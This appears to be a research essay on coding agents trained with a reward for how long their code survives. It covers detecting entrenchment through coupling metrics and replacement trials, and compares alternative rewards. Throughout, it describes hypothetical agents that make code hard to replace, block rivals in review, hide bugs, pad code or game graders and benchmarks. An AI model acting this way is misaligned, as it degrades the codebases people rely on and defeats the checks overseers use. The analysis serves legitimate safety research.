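Existing code may benefit even if the apparent self-preference is really a preference for a style. Suppose the date module has long docstrings and a colleague offers a better module with shorter ones. A reviewing agent that prefers detailed documentation may favour the old module without recognising who wrote it. Using a different model as the reviewer may not help, because it may have a similar preference. When Gemini compared Claude's code with DeepSeek's, it also chose the documented solution 70% of the time.

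The existing code has a further advantage because it helps set the project's style. Later agents copy its conventions, and reviewers reasonably ask for new code to match. A competing change that follows different conventions looks out of place even if it works better. Consistency and documentation have value, so reviewers can reasonably favor them, as long as they don't give them more weight than the difference in what the code does.

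Even a small bias in the reviewer can help the agent. Suppose the reviewer's taste is worth one unit in the earlier model, so that the reviewer replaces the plain function only if the rival is worth more than 8, rather than 7. The function's chance of survival rises from 70% to 80%, but the company's expected value falls only from 6.45 to 6.40, because the additional rivals the reviewer rejects were barely worth adopting. A survival reward could therefore teach an agent to write in whatever style reviewers like, and the company would have little reason to notice.

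Documentation protects code less than forty dependent files do, because whoever writes a competing module can add docstrings in a few minutes. It can also work against existing code, since a well-documented new module may replace a terse old one that does the job better.

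## Detecting entrenchment through coupling analysis and replacement trials

A company that suspects an agent of entrenching the date module can map how the module connects to the rest of the code, or ask someone else to replace the module and measure how hard they find it. Mapping is cheaper because a program can do it in minutes, but it misses much of what makes code hard to replace.

### Counting connections

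*Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) distinguishes a module's incoming dependencies (fan-in) from its outgoing dependencies (fan-out). The date module has a fan-in of 40 because forty files call it. If it calls only a logging file, its fan-out is 1. Fan-in matters more for entrenchment because someone who replaces the module may have to change every file that calls it.

Fan-in usually counts only direct links. If the tax report uses billing and billing uses the date module, a change to the date module could also break the tax report. Propagation cost includes these indirect links. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) defines it as the average share of a system's files that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect.

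To calculate it, count the files that each file can reach by following dependencies, including itself. Then add up the counts and divide by the square of the number of files. Suppose A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. Later, C starts using A and D as well:

| File | Reaches at first | Reaches after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| B | B, C | A, B, C, D |
| C | C | A, B, C, D |
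| D | D | D |
| Propagation cost | 7/16 = 44% | 13/16 = 81% |

Two new links nearly double the propagation cost. The link from C back to A closes a loop of three files, so a change to any of them could now affect the other two. All three also depend on D.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak compared pairs of products that did the same job, one from an open-source community and the other from a smaller, more centralised team. The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in every pair. For financial software, it was 7.7%, compared with 47.1% for the other product. The pattern of links can matter more than their number. The open-source spreadsheet had slightly more direct links for its size than its rival, but its propagation cost was 24%, compared with 54%.

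A company could track propagation cost as an agent works and look more closely whenever it jumps. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) uses the measure similarly, to compare one company's software before and after a refactoring. Comparisons should be between systems of similar size, because propagation cost tends to stay level or fall as a system grows.

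### Files that change together

Files can also be linked without calling each other. Co-change coupling means that files tend to change in the same commits. If ten commits have changed the date module and eight of them also changed billing, the two files are probably connected. *GitCF* (2026) describes a case in HBase, an open-source database, where someone upgraded a library but overlooked the rule that restricted which versions the project allowed. A map of function calls would show no link between a version number and a rule, but the project's history might show one.

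Co-change analysis has its own limitations. It commonly treats all changes in a commit alike, so a commit that reformats the whole repository makes unrelated files look connected. It also shows no link between two files that have never changed together, even if one relies heavily on the other. Such missed links are a particular problem for detecting entrenchment. If engineers are afraid to touch the date module and work around it in other files, it will rarely change alongside anything and will look easy to replace.

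### What the map leaves out

The plain function and the bundle each have forty callers, so they have the same fan-in, and if their other links also match, the same propagation cost. A map of function calls counts one link per calling file, whether the file takes a plain date or unpacks five fields and makes assumptions about each. Counting the fields that each caller uses would distinguish the two designs.

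Even that would miss two million stored invoices, a customer's software that relies on format 7, or an instruction telling later agents never to write another date parser. Complexity measures, such as SlopCodeBench's erosion score, describe the code's internal structure, so they miss these too.

### Trying to replace the module

A replacement trial measures more directly how hard the date module is to replace. The company copies the repository and removes the module from the copy, but keeps the tests of its behaviour and its interface, meaning the functions that other files call and what those functions accept and return. It then asks several independent agents, or people who have never worked on the module, to rebuild it within a fixed limit on time or tokens. The company records how many succeed, how much time or how many tokens they use, and what else they break.

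These results mean little alone, because reading dates may be difficult however well the original author did the job. The company therefore needs to run the same trial on control code that does the same job, passes the same tests and has the same number of callers, but was written by a person or by an agent with no survival reward. Suppose independent agents rebuild 80% of the control modules within the budget but only 50% of the suspect agent's modules. A gap like that would suggest that the suspect agent's code is harder to replace than its job requires.

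A replacement trial that keeps the interface fixed can miss entrenchment caused by the interface itself. If everyone has to return the same bundle with the same fields, the forty callers keep working, and the trial measures only how hard it is to rewrite the code inside. The company should also run a version in which people may return a plain date instead, as long as they update the callers and the whole system still works. This should add little work for the plain function, but for the bundle, the measured effort should now include opening forty files.

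The company should remove tests tied to the old implementation and record how long this takes, because that work is part of the effort of replacing the module. It should also compare the old and new modules on real invoices to catch undocumented behaviour that the remaining tests miss.

The result of a replacement trial can depend heavily on which model rebuilds the code. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write 2,442 functions from real Rust projects. The models received a description of each function and the code that called it, but had to write the first draft without seeing the original. They could then repair drafts that failed. Qwen3.5 35B produced working versions of 66% of the functions, while Olmo3 7B managed 8%. A company that used only the weaker model could conclude that almost all of its code was irreplaceable.

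These weren't clean replacement trials, because during repairs one instance of the model could see the original function and describe the fix to another. But they show why the same agents should try to rebuild both the suspect code and the control code. If the agents can rebuild everything, the company can compare how much effort they needed instead of how often they succeeded.

### Building on a person's code or an agent's

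CodeThread, a framework from Patel and colleagues, provides much of what such a trial needs, though it tests how well agents extend code, not how easily they replace it. An agent makes the same follow-on change to human-written code (human-then-agent) and to code that the same model wrote (agent-then-agent), so a difference in success should come from the starting code or chance.

Patel and colleagues applied this to 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where it completed about 45% of the follow-on tasks on human code and 32% on its own. Some other comparisons used very few tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did 6.2 points better on its own code in one benchmark, but that was a difference of one task out of 16.

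They then examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other. In 65% of them, the agent succeeded on the human version. They used a statistical model to predict which version the agent would succeed on from twelve features, the benchmark, and the agent. Complexity measures barely helped, but the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human version were 1.83 times as high when the versions differed in input checks or error handling.

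Even with all the features, the model explained little, with a McFadden's R² of 0.069 (0 means a model predicts no better than the overall win rate, and 1 means it predicts perfectly). A separate language model reviewed 262 cases where the agent had failed on its own code and that code differed from the human version in more than style, and it traced only 20.6% of the failures to the difference. So a company that screened an agent's code with standard complexity measures would probably miss most of what causes trouble later.

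### Building on a longer history

SWE-Maintain, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, uses three consecutive changes from the history of a real Python project. They had agents attempt the second and third changes starting both from the developers' earlier code and from the agent's own. Five coding systems and two underlying models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

The loss on agents' own code averaged 5.6 percentage points, growing from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. On the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

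In 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier work failed tests from a previous change before the new task began. Pan and colleagues also used a stricter standard, which counts a success only if the new task works and all earlier tests pass. By that standard, the average loss was 14.0 points, and agents that started from failing code succeeded only 1.9% of the time.

The disadvantage disappeared in the 619 pairs where the inherited code passed the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task. By the strict standard, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code in those pairs. On the new task alone, the measure that showed the 5.6-point loss, they did 1.1 points worse (interval −3.8 to +1.6). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

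These tasks were also easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents met the strict standard in about 54% of them, compared with 24% of the tasks where their own earlier work was broken. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to harder tasks.

Pan and colleagues checked whether structural measures could predict when an agent's earlier code would hinder it. Neither the number of affected dependents nor how closely the agent's change matched the project's past co-change patterns predicted this. But there were only 36 such cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

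### How far the two studies disagree

CodeThread kept only agent code that passed the existing tests, so its losses should be compared with the 619 clean pairs in SWE-Maintain, not with the 5.6-point average. The two studies still conflict somewhat when compared this way.

The studies disagree less on ordinary bug fixes. CodeThread's average loss on those was about 4 points, only just outside the SWE-Maintain interval for the new task alone. Its largest average loss, about 8 points, was on refactoring tasks, and SWE-Maintain leaves out refactorings that don't change a program's behaviour. That omission and the smaller changes in SWE-Maintain could together explain much of the disagreement. The studies also used different models, and both ran each attempt only once.

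Both designs favor the developers' code, because the later tasks and most of the tests come from the developers' own history. In one SWE-Maintain example, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined some replacement names for the whole module, while the agent fixed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed two rounds of tests. By the third round, the benchmark had added later code from the real project that used the developers' names, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version. The developers' fix was more thorough, but the project's later code was also built on it.

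Neither study tests for entrenchment, because nobody had to replace the inherited code and the agents weren't rewarded for keeping it in place. In both studies, the same model wrote and changed the agent code, so they can't show whether that code would be harder for a different agent to change.

### Measuring the author's advantage

To find out whether code is easier for its own author, a company can cross who wrote it with who changes it. Suppose agents X, Y and Z each write modules for the same set of jobs, and then each agent makes the same changes to all of them. These invented numbers show how often the changes succeed:

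| Author of the code | X changes it | Y changes it | Z changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 65% | 60% |
| Y | 75% | 72% | 65% |
| Z | 75% | 70% | 65% |

X beats Y by 17 points on X's code. It also beats Y by 5 points on Z's code, which neither of them wrote, so 5 of the 17 points come from X being a better programmer. The other 12 are X's author-specific advantage. Comparing X with Z, using Y's code as the neutral case, also gives 12 points.

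The table also shows that X's code is harder for other agents. Y does 5 points worse on X's code than on Z's, and Z does 5 points worse on X's code than on Y's. The bundle might instead produce a pattern in which every agent, including X, struggles with X's code. That code could still be entrenched, but X would have no special advantage in changing it.

With only X and Y, a company couldn't separate X's advantage on its own code from Y's advantage on its own. The gap between X and Y is 17 points on X's code and 3 points on Y's. The 14-point difference combines X's 12-point advantage with Y's 2-point advantage.

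The same calculation works on real results from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, which tested reviewing, not later maintenance. When Claude Opus 4.7 had written the draft, Claude's review left 91.4% of solutions correct and Codex's left 82.8%. This 8.6-point gap overstates the advantage of reviewing one's own draft, because Claude was also the better reviewer of Codex's drafts, by 5.2 points. The difference between the two gaps is both models' combined advantage on their own drafts. It is 3.4 points, or 4 of the 116 problems, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

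Zhong and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, in which five models each edited their own code and code written by the others. The four models with downloadable weights tended to make smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code. This happened in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. Some of the extra editing was a matter of taste. For example, Olmo3 7B needlessly renamed `tmp_dir` to `td` in another model's function.

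Smaller edits didn't reliably produce better results, because models weren't always most successful on their own code. The comparison was also imperfect because each model could be tested as an author only on functions it had managed to write, which left 603 editing tasks for Qwen and 79 for Olmo3 7B. A company measuring author-specific advantage should use only jobs that every author completed.

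This editing habit could distort survival figures. If a company uses one model for everything, and that model makes smaller edits to its own code, its lines may last longer without being any harder for others to replace.

An author may also do better because it has information that others lack. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), agents took over tasks that other agents had left unfinished. In all nine pairings of three earlier models with three successors, the successor typically needed fewer steps when it could read the full record of the earlier model's work than when it had only the repository. Notes gave most of that saving.

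To keep this out of the measurement, every agent should start with only the repository. The company can then repeat the trial with the author's notes available. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a similar design to study switching models mid-task, keeping the edited files the same and varying how much history the next model receives. If X has an advantage only when it can read its private notes, the company can remove most of that advantage by putting the notes in the repository.

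### Why high coupling doesn't reveal an incentive

Code can be tightly coupled because many parts of a program need it. If a company told its agents to share code, for example, it would expect more files to depend on a shared date module. Tightly coupled files also lasted longest in the commercial product that MacCormack and colleagues studied in 2007, even though no coding agent had written them to earn a survival reward.

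A team's structure can also produce coupling. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak interpret the differences between their matched products as evidence that software tends to mirror the organisation that builds it. Solaris, for example, had a propagation cost of 22.6%, compared with 7.2% for Linux, and a change to an average Solaris file could affect more than 2,400 others. These figures do not show that its engineers were trying to protect their files from deletion.

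It helps to check who added the dependencies. If the agent made the logging code depend on its date module just to print today's date, that is more suspicious than a colleague choosing to use the module for billing. But an agent that simply reuses code too readily might do the same thing.

Low coupling doesn't rule out entrenchment, since an agent could protect a loosely coupled module by rejecting every proposed replacement in review. Code can also fail a replacement trial because it was written carelessly, so finding out whether a survival reward caused the failure requires changing the reward and seeing whether the agent's code changes.

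### The decisive experiment

Researchers could take several identical copies of one agent and train half on passing tests and the other half on passing tests plus a survival reward, with the same tasks and amount of training. They could also train some copies on survival scores taken from randomly chosen modules, which would show whether adding any noisy reward makes code harder to replace.

The training environment has to give code a real chance of being replaced. In a simulated company, new requirements and rival modules could appear from time to time, and other agents acting as maintainers would decide whether to switch. A simulated year might pass in hours, so training wouldn't have to wait for real colleagues to rewrite the code.

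Each trained copy would then write modules for jobs it hadn't seen. Researchers would pair modules of equal quality from the two groups, judging quality by hidden tests, speed and how well the modules served their callers. Independent agents would try to replace both modules in each pair without knowing which group had written which.

If the survival reward only led agents to write better code, their modules would last longer but be as easy to replace as other modules of the same quality. Entrenchment would make them harder to replace than those other modules, and both effects could occur together. Researchers should also report results for all modules, because matching by quality can pair unrepresentative ones. For example, if survival training mostly improves quality, matching may pair the worst modules from the survival-trained agents with the best from the comparison group.

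The experiment would need several training runs in each group, because one run might pick up the bundle habit by luck, and even ten thousand modules from that run would only show the same habit. If independent agents could replace 70% of one group's modules and 60% of the other's, researchers would also need about 360 modules from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if modules from the same run resembled each other.

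Varying the survival window would provide a further check. A reward that arrives before any rival module appears should have little effect on the effort needed to replace the agent's code, and the effect should grow as more rivals appear within the window. Replacement trials miss social tactics, so the researchers should let the trained agents review rival modules and edit instruction files, then count how many better alternatives they block.

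Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing coding agents trained with and without a survival reward. Searches of preprints posted since October 2025 found none, although a developer could have run one privately or described it in a blog post. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes an agent that tries to gain storage space, and records of its successful strategies go into later training data. However, no maintainer decides whether to keep the agent's code in a shared project.

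The training half of the experiment looks feasible. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for a different reward, between ordinary training on test results and training in which a second agent also ranks the passing solutions by quality. The ranked version achieved higher pass rates later in training on one benchmark and needed fewer steps. A survival reward would need a more elaborate environment, because the training system has to simulate what later happens to the code.

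A company that already chooses between versions of its agent by how long their edits last could get a partial answer sooner by running replacement trials on code from the winning and losing versions. The versions would differ in other ways, so one comparison would prove little. But if the winners' code was repeatedly harder to replace at the same quality, the company would have good reason to stop choosing versions by how long their edits last.

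## Rewards for downstream quality that do not depend on persistence

A developer has at least five ways to reward an agent for how well its code turns out without rewarding it for keeping that code in place. They need different data, and an agent could cheat each of them differently. Some discourage code that is hard to replace, while others only stop rewarding it.

The table scores the three versions of the date module from the earlier model. The plain function has value v = 6 and replacement cost c = 1, the bundle has v = 6 and c = 3, and the better plain function has v = 8 and c = 1. Each row uses its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Several rows rely on invented links from v and c to what a developer could measure.

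| Reward | Plain function | Bundle | Better plain function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, for comparison | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follow-on tasks | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Charge for later bug fixes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average quality per day | 6.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Value of the whole repository | 6.45 | 6.05 | 8.05 |
| Immediate grading | 4.45 | 3.80 | 5.00 |

At least while the agent isn't cheating, all five alternative rewards rank the better function first, and none scores the bundle above the plain function.

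### Follow-on tasks for an independent agent

The developer can give the finished code to a second agent, along with n later tasks that the first agent never saw. The first agent's reward is

R = (1/n) Σ (s − λe)

Here s is 1 if the second agent completes a task without breaking earlier tests and 0 otherwise, e is the share of its budget that the second agent uses, and λ is the weight on effort. The developer needs realistic tasks, tests for each one, and enough computing power to run the second agent many times. But nobody has to wait weeks, and the first agent loses no reward if the second one deletes its code.

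The table assumes that the second agent completes v/10 of the tasks, uses c/10 of its budget on each, and that λ is 1. The reward is then (v − c)/10, which penalises replacement cost too heavily. The owner of the plain function bears c only when a rival replaces it, which happens 30% of the time, and benefits from v the other 70%. Near that case, λ should therefore be about 0.43. With λ at 1, a module with v = 5 and c = 0 would tie with the plain function, even though the module is worth 6.25 to the owner and the plain function 6.45. Agents would learn to build in flexibility that the company rarely uses.

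Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define a program's maintenance cost in a similar way, as the expected effort of a series of changes:

M(C₀) = E[Σ γⁱ · M(Cᵢ → Cᵢ₊₁)]

Cᵢ is the program after i changes, M(Cᵢ → Cᵢ₊₁) is the effort of the next change, and γ is a discount factor. Simulating every possible sequence of changes is impractical, so the MaintainBench benchmark estimates the effort from single changes to the original program. It alters existing Python problems in four ways: extending what the program does, changing its interface, changing its data structures, or requiring better error handling. A fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then adapts each program to the new requirements.

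They used the benchmark to test MaintainCoder, a team of agents that plans a program's structure before writing and debugging it. On problems of mixed difficulty, the fixed model correctly adapted GPT-4o-mini's ordinary code within five tries 35.5% of the time. This rose to 50.5% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the code through MaintainCoder. Without the debugging agent, the figure fell to 40.0%, so much of the gain came from debugging. MaintainCoder doesn't train a model, but a developer could use the benchmark's scores as a reward.

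How effort is measured would matter, though. The number of lines changed to adapt MaintainCoder's programs was 29.4% of their original length, compared with 140% for the ordinary programs. But the number itself was slightly higher, at 19.0 compared with 17.0, so the percentage was lower because the original programs were longer. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because refactoring often adds lines that make later work easier. An agent rewarded for a low percentage could pad its code to reduce it.

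Testing single changes would also miss most of the extra work the bundle causes. On merge day, no other files use the date module, so it is easy to replace. The follow-on tasks would have to include adding the forty callers first and replacing the module afterwards.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) offers longer sequences, with 69 tasks of 5–15 dependent steps and a separate check after each step. One agent completes every step, so a developer using these tasks to reward downstream quality would have to give later steps to other agents. Otherwise, the first agent could raise its reward by following conventions that only it understands. The developer should also vary the later agents, or the first may learn to write code for one particular model.

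An agent could also cheat by finding out what the follow-on tasks are, which may be easy if they come from a public project's history. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports that agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring for such behaviour reduced the rate of tasks solved by hacking from 28.6% to 0.6% across three benchmarks. Monitoring may not catch an agent that guesses the tasks correctly, but anticipating likely changes, such as that an invoicing company might expand to Britain, is also good engineering.

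### Charging only for later bug fixes

A developer who already tracks what happens to merged code could stop penalising every change and penalise only repairs:

R = T − λB

The reward can be T − λB, where T is 1 if the agent solved the original task and 0 if it didn't, B is the number of later commits that fix a bug in its code, and λ is the penalty for each of those commits. If the agent wrote a date module, a colleague can then extend it or replace it with something better without lowering the agent's reward. To count B, the developer needs the project's history, a way to follow lines as they move, and a classifier that recognises bug fixes and that the agent can't mislead through its commit messages.

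The table assumes that λ is 1, that the expected number of bugs is (10 − v)/10, and that someone fixes every bug. If engineers sometimes leave a bug alone because the code is hard to change, a higher c benefits the agent again. Suppose they fix only a share 1 − c/10 of the bugs. The plain function then scores 0.64, the bundle 0.72 and the better function 0.82, so the agent gains by writing the bundle instead of the plain function.

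The agent could also hide bugs. If the date module returns a blank whenever something goes wrong, it will cause fewer crashes for anyone to investigate. An agent that finds a mistake in its own old code would lose reward by fixing it, so it has a reason not to report it.

Penalizing the coding agent for faults would be safer than penalizing it for fixes. Every month, an independent agent could run a sample of real invoices through the module and check the dates. The penalty would apply whether or not anyone had repaired the fault, and the developer could waive it for faults that the coding agent reported first. Audits like this work well for dates, which have right answers, but less well for something like a confusing screen layout.

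### Average quality per day in place

If a developer scores a module's quality every day and adds up the scores, code that lasts longer earns more. Dividing by the number of days T removes that gain:

R = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T)/T

The daily score q could be based on the share of invoices the module reads correctly, its speed and how often it fails. It shouldn't depend on whether anyone has changed the code, because that would bring back the survival reward.

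Suppose there are two periods, one before a rival appears and one after, and that q equals v in both. The expected lifetime total is v(1 + S), where S is the probability of survival. The total is 10.2 for the plain function, 11.4 for the bundle and 15.2 for the better function, so it still rewards a higher c. The averages per surviving period are 6, 6 and 8. Using the average doesn't discourage the bundle, so an agent might still write it out of carelessness.

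An agent can raise its average by replacing a module before its faults appear. If the date module scores 8 for 90 days and then falls to 2 when the company expands to Britain, its average after 180 days is 5. If the agent replaces it on day 90, the old module keeps its average of 8 and the new one is scored afresh. An agent with enough access could rewrite its own modules every few months, which would be expensive and risky for the company.

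The developer could prevent this by scoring every module over the same 180 days, including deleted modules. For the date module, this only requires running the old code on the newer invoices in a separate copy of the repository. Scoring deleted code is much harder if it writes to a database or affects what customers do next.

A plain average also gives a module that lasted one day as much weight as one that lasted a year, although one day's score is far less reliable. Weighting the reward by days would fix that but would reward persistence again. Fixed-length scoring avoids both problems.

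### The value of the whole repository

The developer could instead reward the agent for how much better the repository becomes, whoever writes the code:

R = V_end − V_start − K

V is the value of the repository, and K is the cost of the work done in between. In the earlier model, this gives the agent the same expected score as the owner.

The agent can now gain from having its code replaced. Suppose someone offers a rival worth 8. If the agent wrote the plain function, the company replaces it at a cost of 1 and the agent gets 7. If the agent wrote the bundle, replacing it would cost 3, so the company keeps it and the agent gets only 6.

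The disadvantage is that an agent's choice affects its reward much less than everything else that happens. If the reward depended on the date module alone, a developer would need about 36 examples each of the plain function and the bundle to have a good chance of detecting the 0.40 difference. If each repository also contained 99 other modules whose values varied independently by as much as the plain function's, the developer would need about 6,800 of each. In a simulation, the developer could reduce this noise by running two copies of the repository with different date modules and the same later events.

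An agent can exploit this reward by working on projects that are already improving and collecting credit for other people's work. It may also be able to inflate the measure of value. For example, if V is the number of passing tests, the agent can add hundreds of trivial tests.

*SWE-CI* avoids that last problem by fixing the tests in advance. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project, and the target is a version that the developers reached an average of 233 days and 71 commits later. An "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a published release with 226 tasks.

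After each round i, the benchmark calculates a score aᵢ. It is 0 if the code passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the developers' later version, and −1 if it passes none. The overall EvoScore is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Both have an EvoScore of 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the first agent still has 0.6 and the second has 0.77. If γ is extremely high, only the last round matters, so an agent that makes a mess but passes all the tests by the end gets full marks.

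Of the 20 models tested, most completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a working test, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Those results are from March 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do much better.

EvoScore would need changes before a developer could use it to reward code that others can build on. The same model normally plays both architect and programmer, so it could benefit from its own private conventions. Both roles can also read the tests. A high score may mean that the model is good at solving new problems rather than that its earlier code made them easier. Having the same independent programmer build on different agents' code would help to separate these two explanations.

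### Who trains on later outcomes?

No published work appears to train a coding agent on scores from SWE-CI or MaintainBench. The review by Masud and colleagues, which covers papers up to December 2025, sorts rewards into execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval, coverage and preference. It has no category for how easily someone else can maintain the code.

*WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to rewarding downstream quality without depending on persistence. It combines related pull requests from real projects into 3,200 larger training tasks and records which changes depend on which. The reward gives credit for passing new tests, completing changes in a way that respects those dependencies, and solving the whole task, then subtracts a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass.

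Suppose a payment reminder feature depends on support for British dates. If the date support passes only half its tests, the reminder feature can get at most half its dependency credit, even if it passes all its own tests. Li and colleagues report that training with this reward worked better than rewarding only complete success or counting passed tests. But the agent sees the whole task at once and submits one patch, so nobody has to build on its code afterwards. The reward encourages reliable underlying code only to the extent that the current tests check it.

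### Grading the patch immediately

The developer can also judge code quality on the day the agent writes it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, published by researchers at Xiaomi in September 2026, describes a way to do this during training. The model attempts each task 16 times. A grading agent then compares the attempts, reading the code and running checks where needed, and scores each one that passed the tests from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Their weighted average is

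W = 0.30·approach + 0.25·precision + 0.20·minimality + 0.15·side effects + 0.10·consistency

A high score for minimality means the patch contains only necessary changes, and a high score for side effects means it leaves unrelated behaviour and public interfaces unchanged. In the table, the plain function scores 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the bundle scores 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, and the better function scores 5 on everything.

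The grader sorts the solutions into three tiers, ranks them within each tier, and assigns each a factor f between 0.2 and 1. In the basic version of the method, each passing attempt then gets credit of

A = (1 − p)·f/f̄

where p is the share of all attempts that passed and f̄ is the average factor among them. This moves credit from worse solutions to better ones without changing the total. If the three date modules pass and a fourth attempt fails, ordinary training gives each module +0.25. With grading, the better function gets 0.27, the plain function 0.25 and the bundle 0.23.

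However, the grader may not reward foresight. Suppose it gives the better function only 3 for minimality because it judges support for British dates unnecessary. The better function's weighted average is still 4.6, above the plain function's 4.45. But the top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion, so the better function drops to the second tier. The plain function now gets 0.33, the better function 0.28 and the bundle 0.13.

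Xiaomi tested the method on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model. Without grading, the model's success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, fell from 58.5% at training step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when the researchers stopped the run. With grading, it was 62.2% at step 28 and peaked at 63.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository issues, the ungraded model levelled off at about 59%, while the graded one reached 62.5%.

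The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 compare the two models' solutions on 30 tasks without telling it which model wrote which. The graded model averaged 4.03 out of 5 for quality and the ungraded one 3.70. This shows that training improved what the criteria measure, even when a different grader applied them. It doesn't show that the code was easier to maintain, because the criteria were the same and nobody later changed the code.

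Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a similar approach in a commercial coding model. The company penalises complexity, duplication, dead code and departures from the project's conventions, and rewards small patches and reuse. Its model scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than the model it started from. Graders can also assess code that doesn't run on its own, and *Themis* (2026) argues for training reward models that score such code on several criteria.

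An agent could exploit immediate grading by writing whatever the grader scores highly, or by avoiding large changes that the project needs. *SWE-CI* tested 20 models, and all of them solved tasks with fewer changed lines than human developers, but their code scored worse on a standard maintainability index. The human developers may have used some of the extra lines to improve the code's structure.

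Rewarding small patches could even help entrenched code survive. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on the product of two scores, one for making small edits and one for building and passing tests. This halved the size of its edits and usually improved its success rate. Smaller edits are useful when a model needlessly renames variables. But replacing the bundle means editing forty files, so an agent trained with this reward may prefer to add a small workaround.

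### Adding a coupling penalty to a survival reward

A developer might prefer to keep the survival reward and subtract a penalty for coupling:

R = S − κk

S is the probability of survival, k is measured coupling and κ is the size of the penalty. In the earlier model, each unit of c adds 0.1 to S, so a penalty of 0.1 per unit would cancel that gain if k captured all of c.

A coupling penalty won't remove the incentive to entrench, because coupling measures miss much of what makes code hard to replace. If k counts only callers, for example, the bundle gets the same penalty as the plain function and keeps its advantage of 0.2. Penalising the measured forms of entrenchment makes the unmeasured ones more attractive. It also discourages useful sharing, because three separate date readers may have lower coupling than one good shared module.

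Other measures of code quality have similar limits. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that optimising a single automated measure invites gaming. Some agents satisfied a code analyser without satisfying reviewers, and some learned to write trivial code. Kadam also ran tests comparing two methods: repeatedly giving models an analyser's feedback, and choosing the best of several attempts. Feedback was clearly better only at reducing the number of issues the analyser counted, and a separate judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

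Combining measures helps only if they cover different problems, and their results can conflict. When Wang and colleagues tested another team of agents with GPT-4o-mini, the team's code scored better than the model's ordinary code on a maintainability index but worse on complexity.

A quality penalty makes more sense alongside a reward for passing tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* describes using automated analysis to train models to avoid security flaws and maintainability problems such as missing type annotations. The analysis could still miss a neatly annotated module that bundles separate pieces of code together, but the agent would get no extra reward for making that module hard to replace.

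## Training methods that remove the gain from blocking replacement

A developer can also keep the delayed survival signal and change how the agent learns from it. Path-specific objectives still count survival, but leave out any survival gained by making the code harder to replace. A method called MONA ignores later outcomes and scores each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be. A developer could also shorten the reward window, so that the agent is scored before anyone is likely to propose a replacement. Nobody appears to have tried path-specific objectives or MONA on a coding agent rewarded for its code's survival, so applying them to the date module means extrapolating from simpler experiments.

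### Cutting one route to the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path to collect the reward of 10.

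A path-specific agent gets its score in a modified model of the world where barging doesn't move the person. The short path stays blocked in that model, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. The agent still responds to what actually happens, so it takes the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

A penalty for barging would work just as well here. The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call "delicate", meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to deliberately influence in harmful ways. The difficulty of replacing code fits this description fairly well, because coupling measures miss much of it and maintainers sometimes have good reasons to increase it.

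Ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward, a is the agent's action, and Z(a) is the resulting value of the delicate variable. A path-specific objective replaces Z(a) with Z(ā), where ā is a default action. The agent's choice can still raise U directly, but not by changing Z.

For the date module, U is survival and Z is the replacement cost c. If the default is the plain function, c stays at 1 and the score is (v + 1)/10:

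| | Plain function | Bundle | Better plain function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survival reward | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Survival with c held at 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

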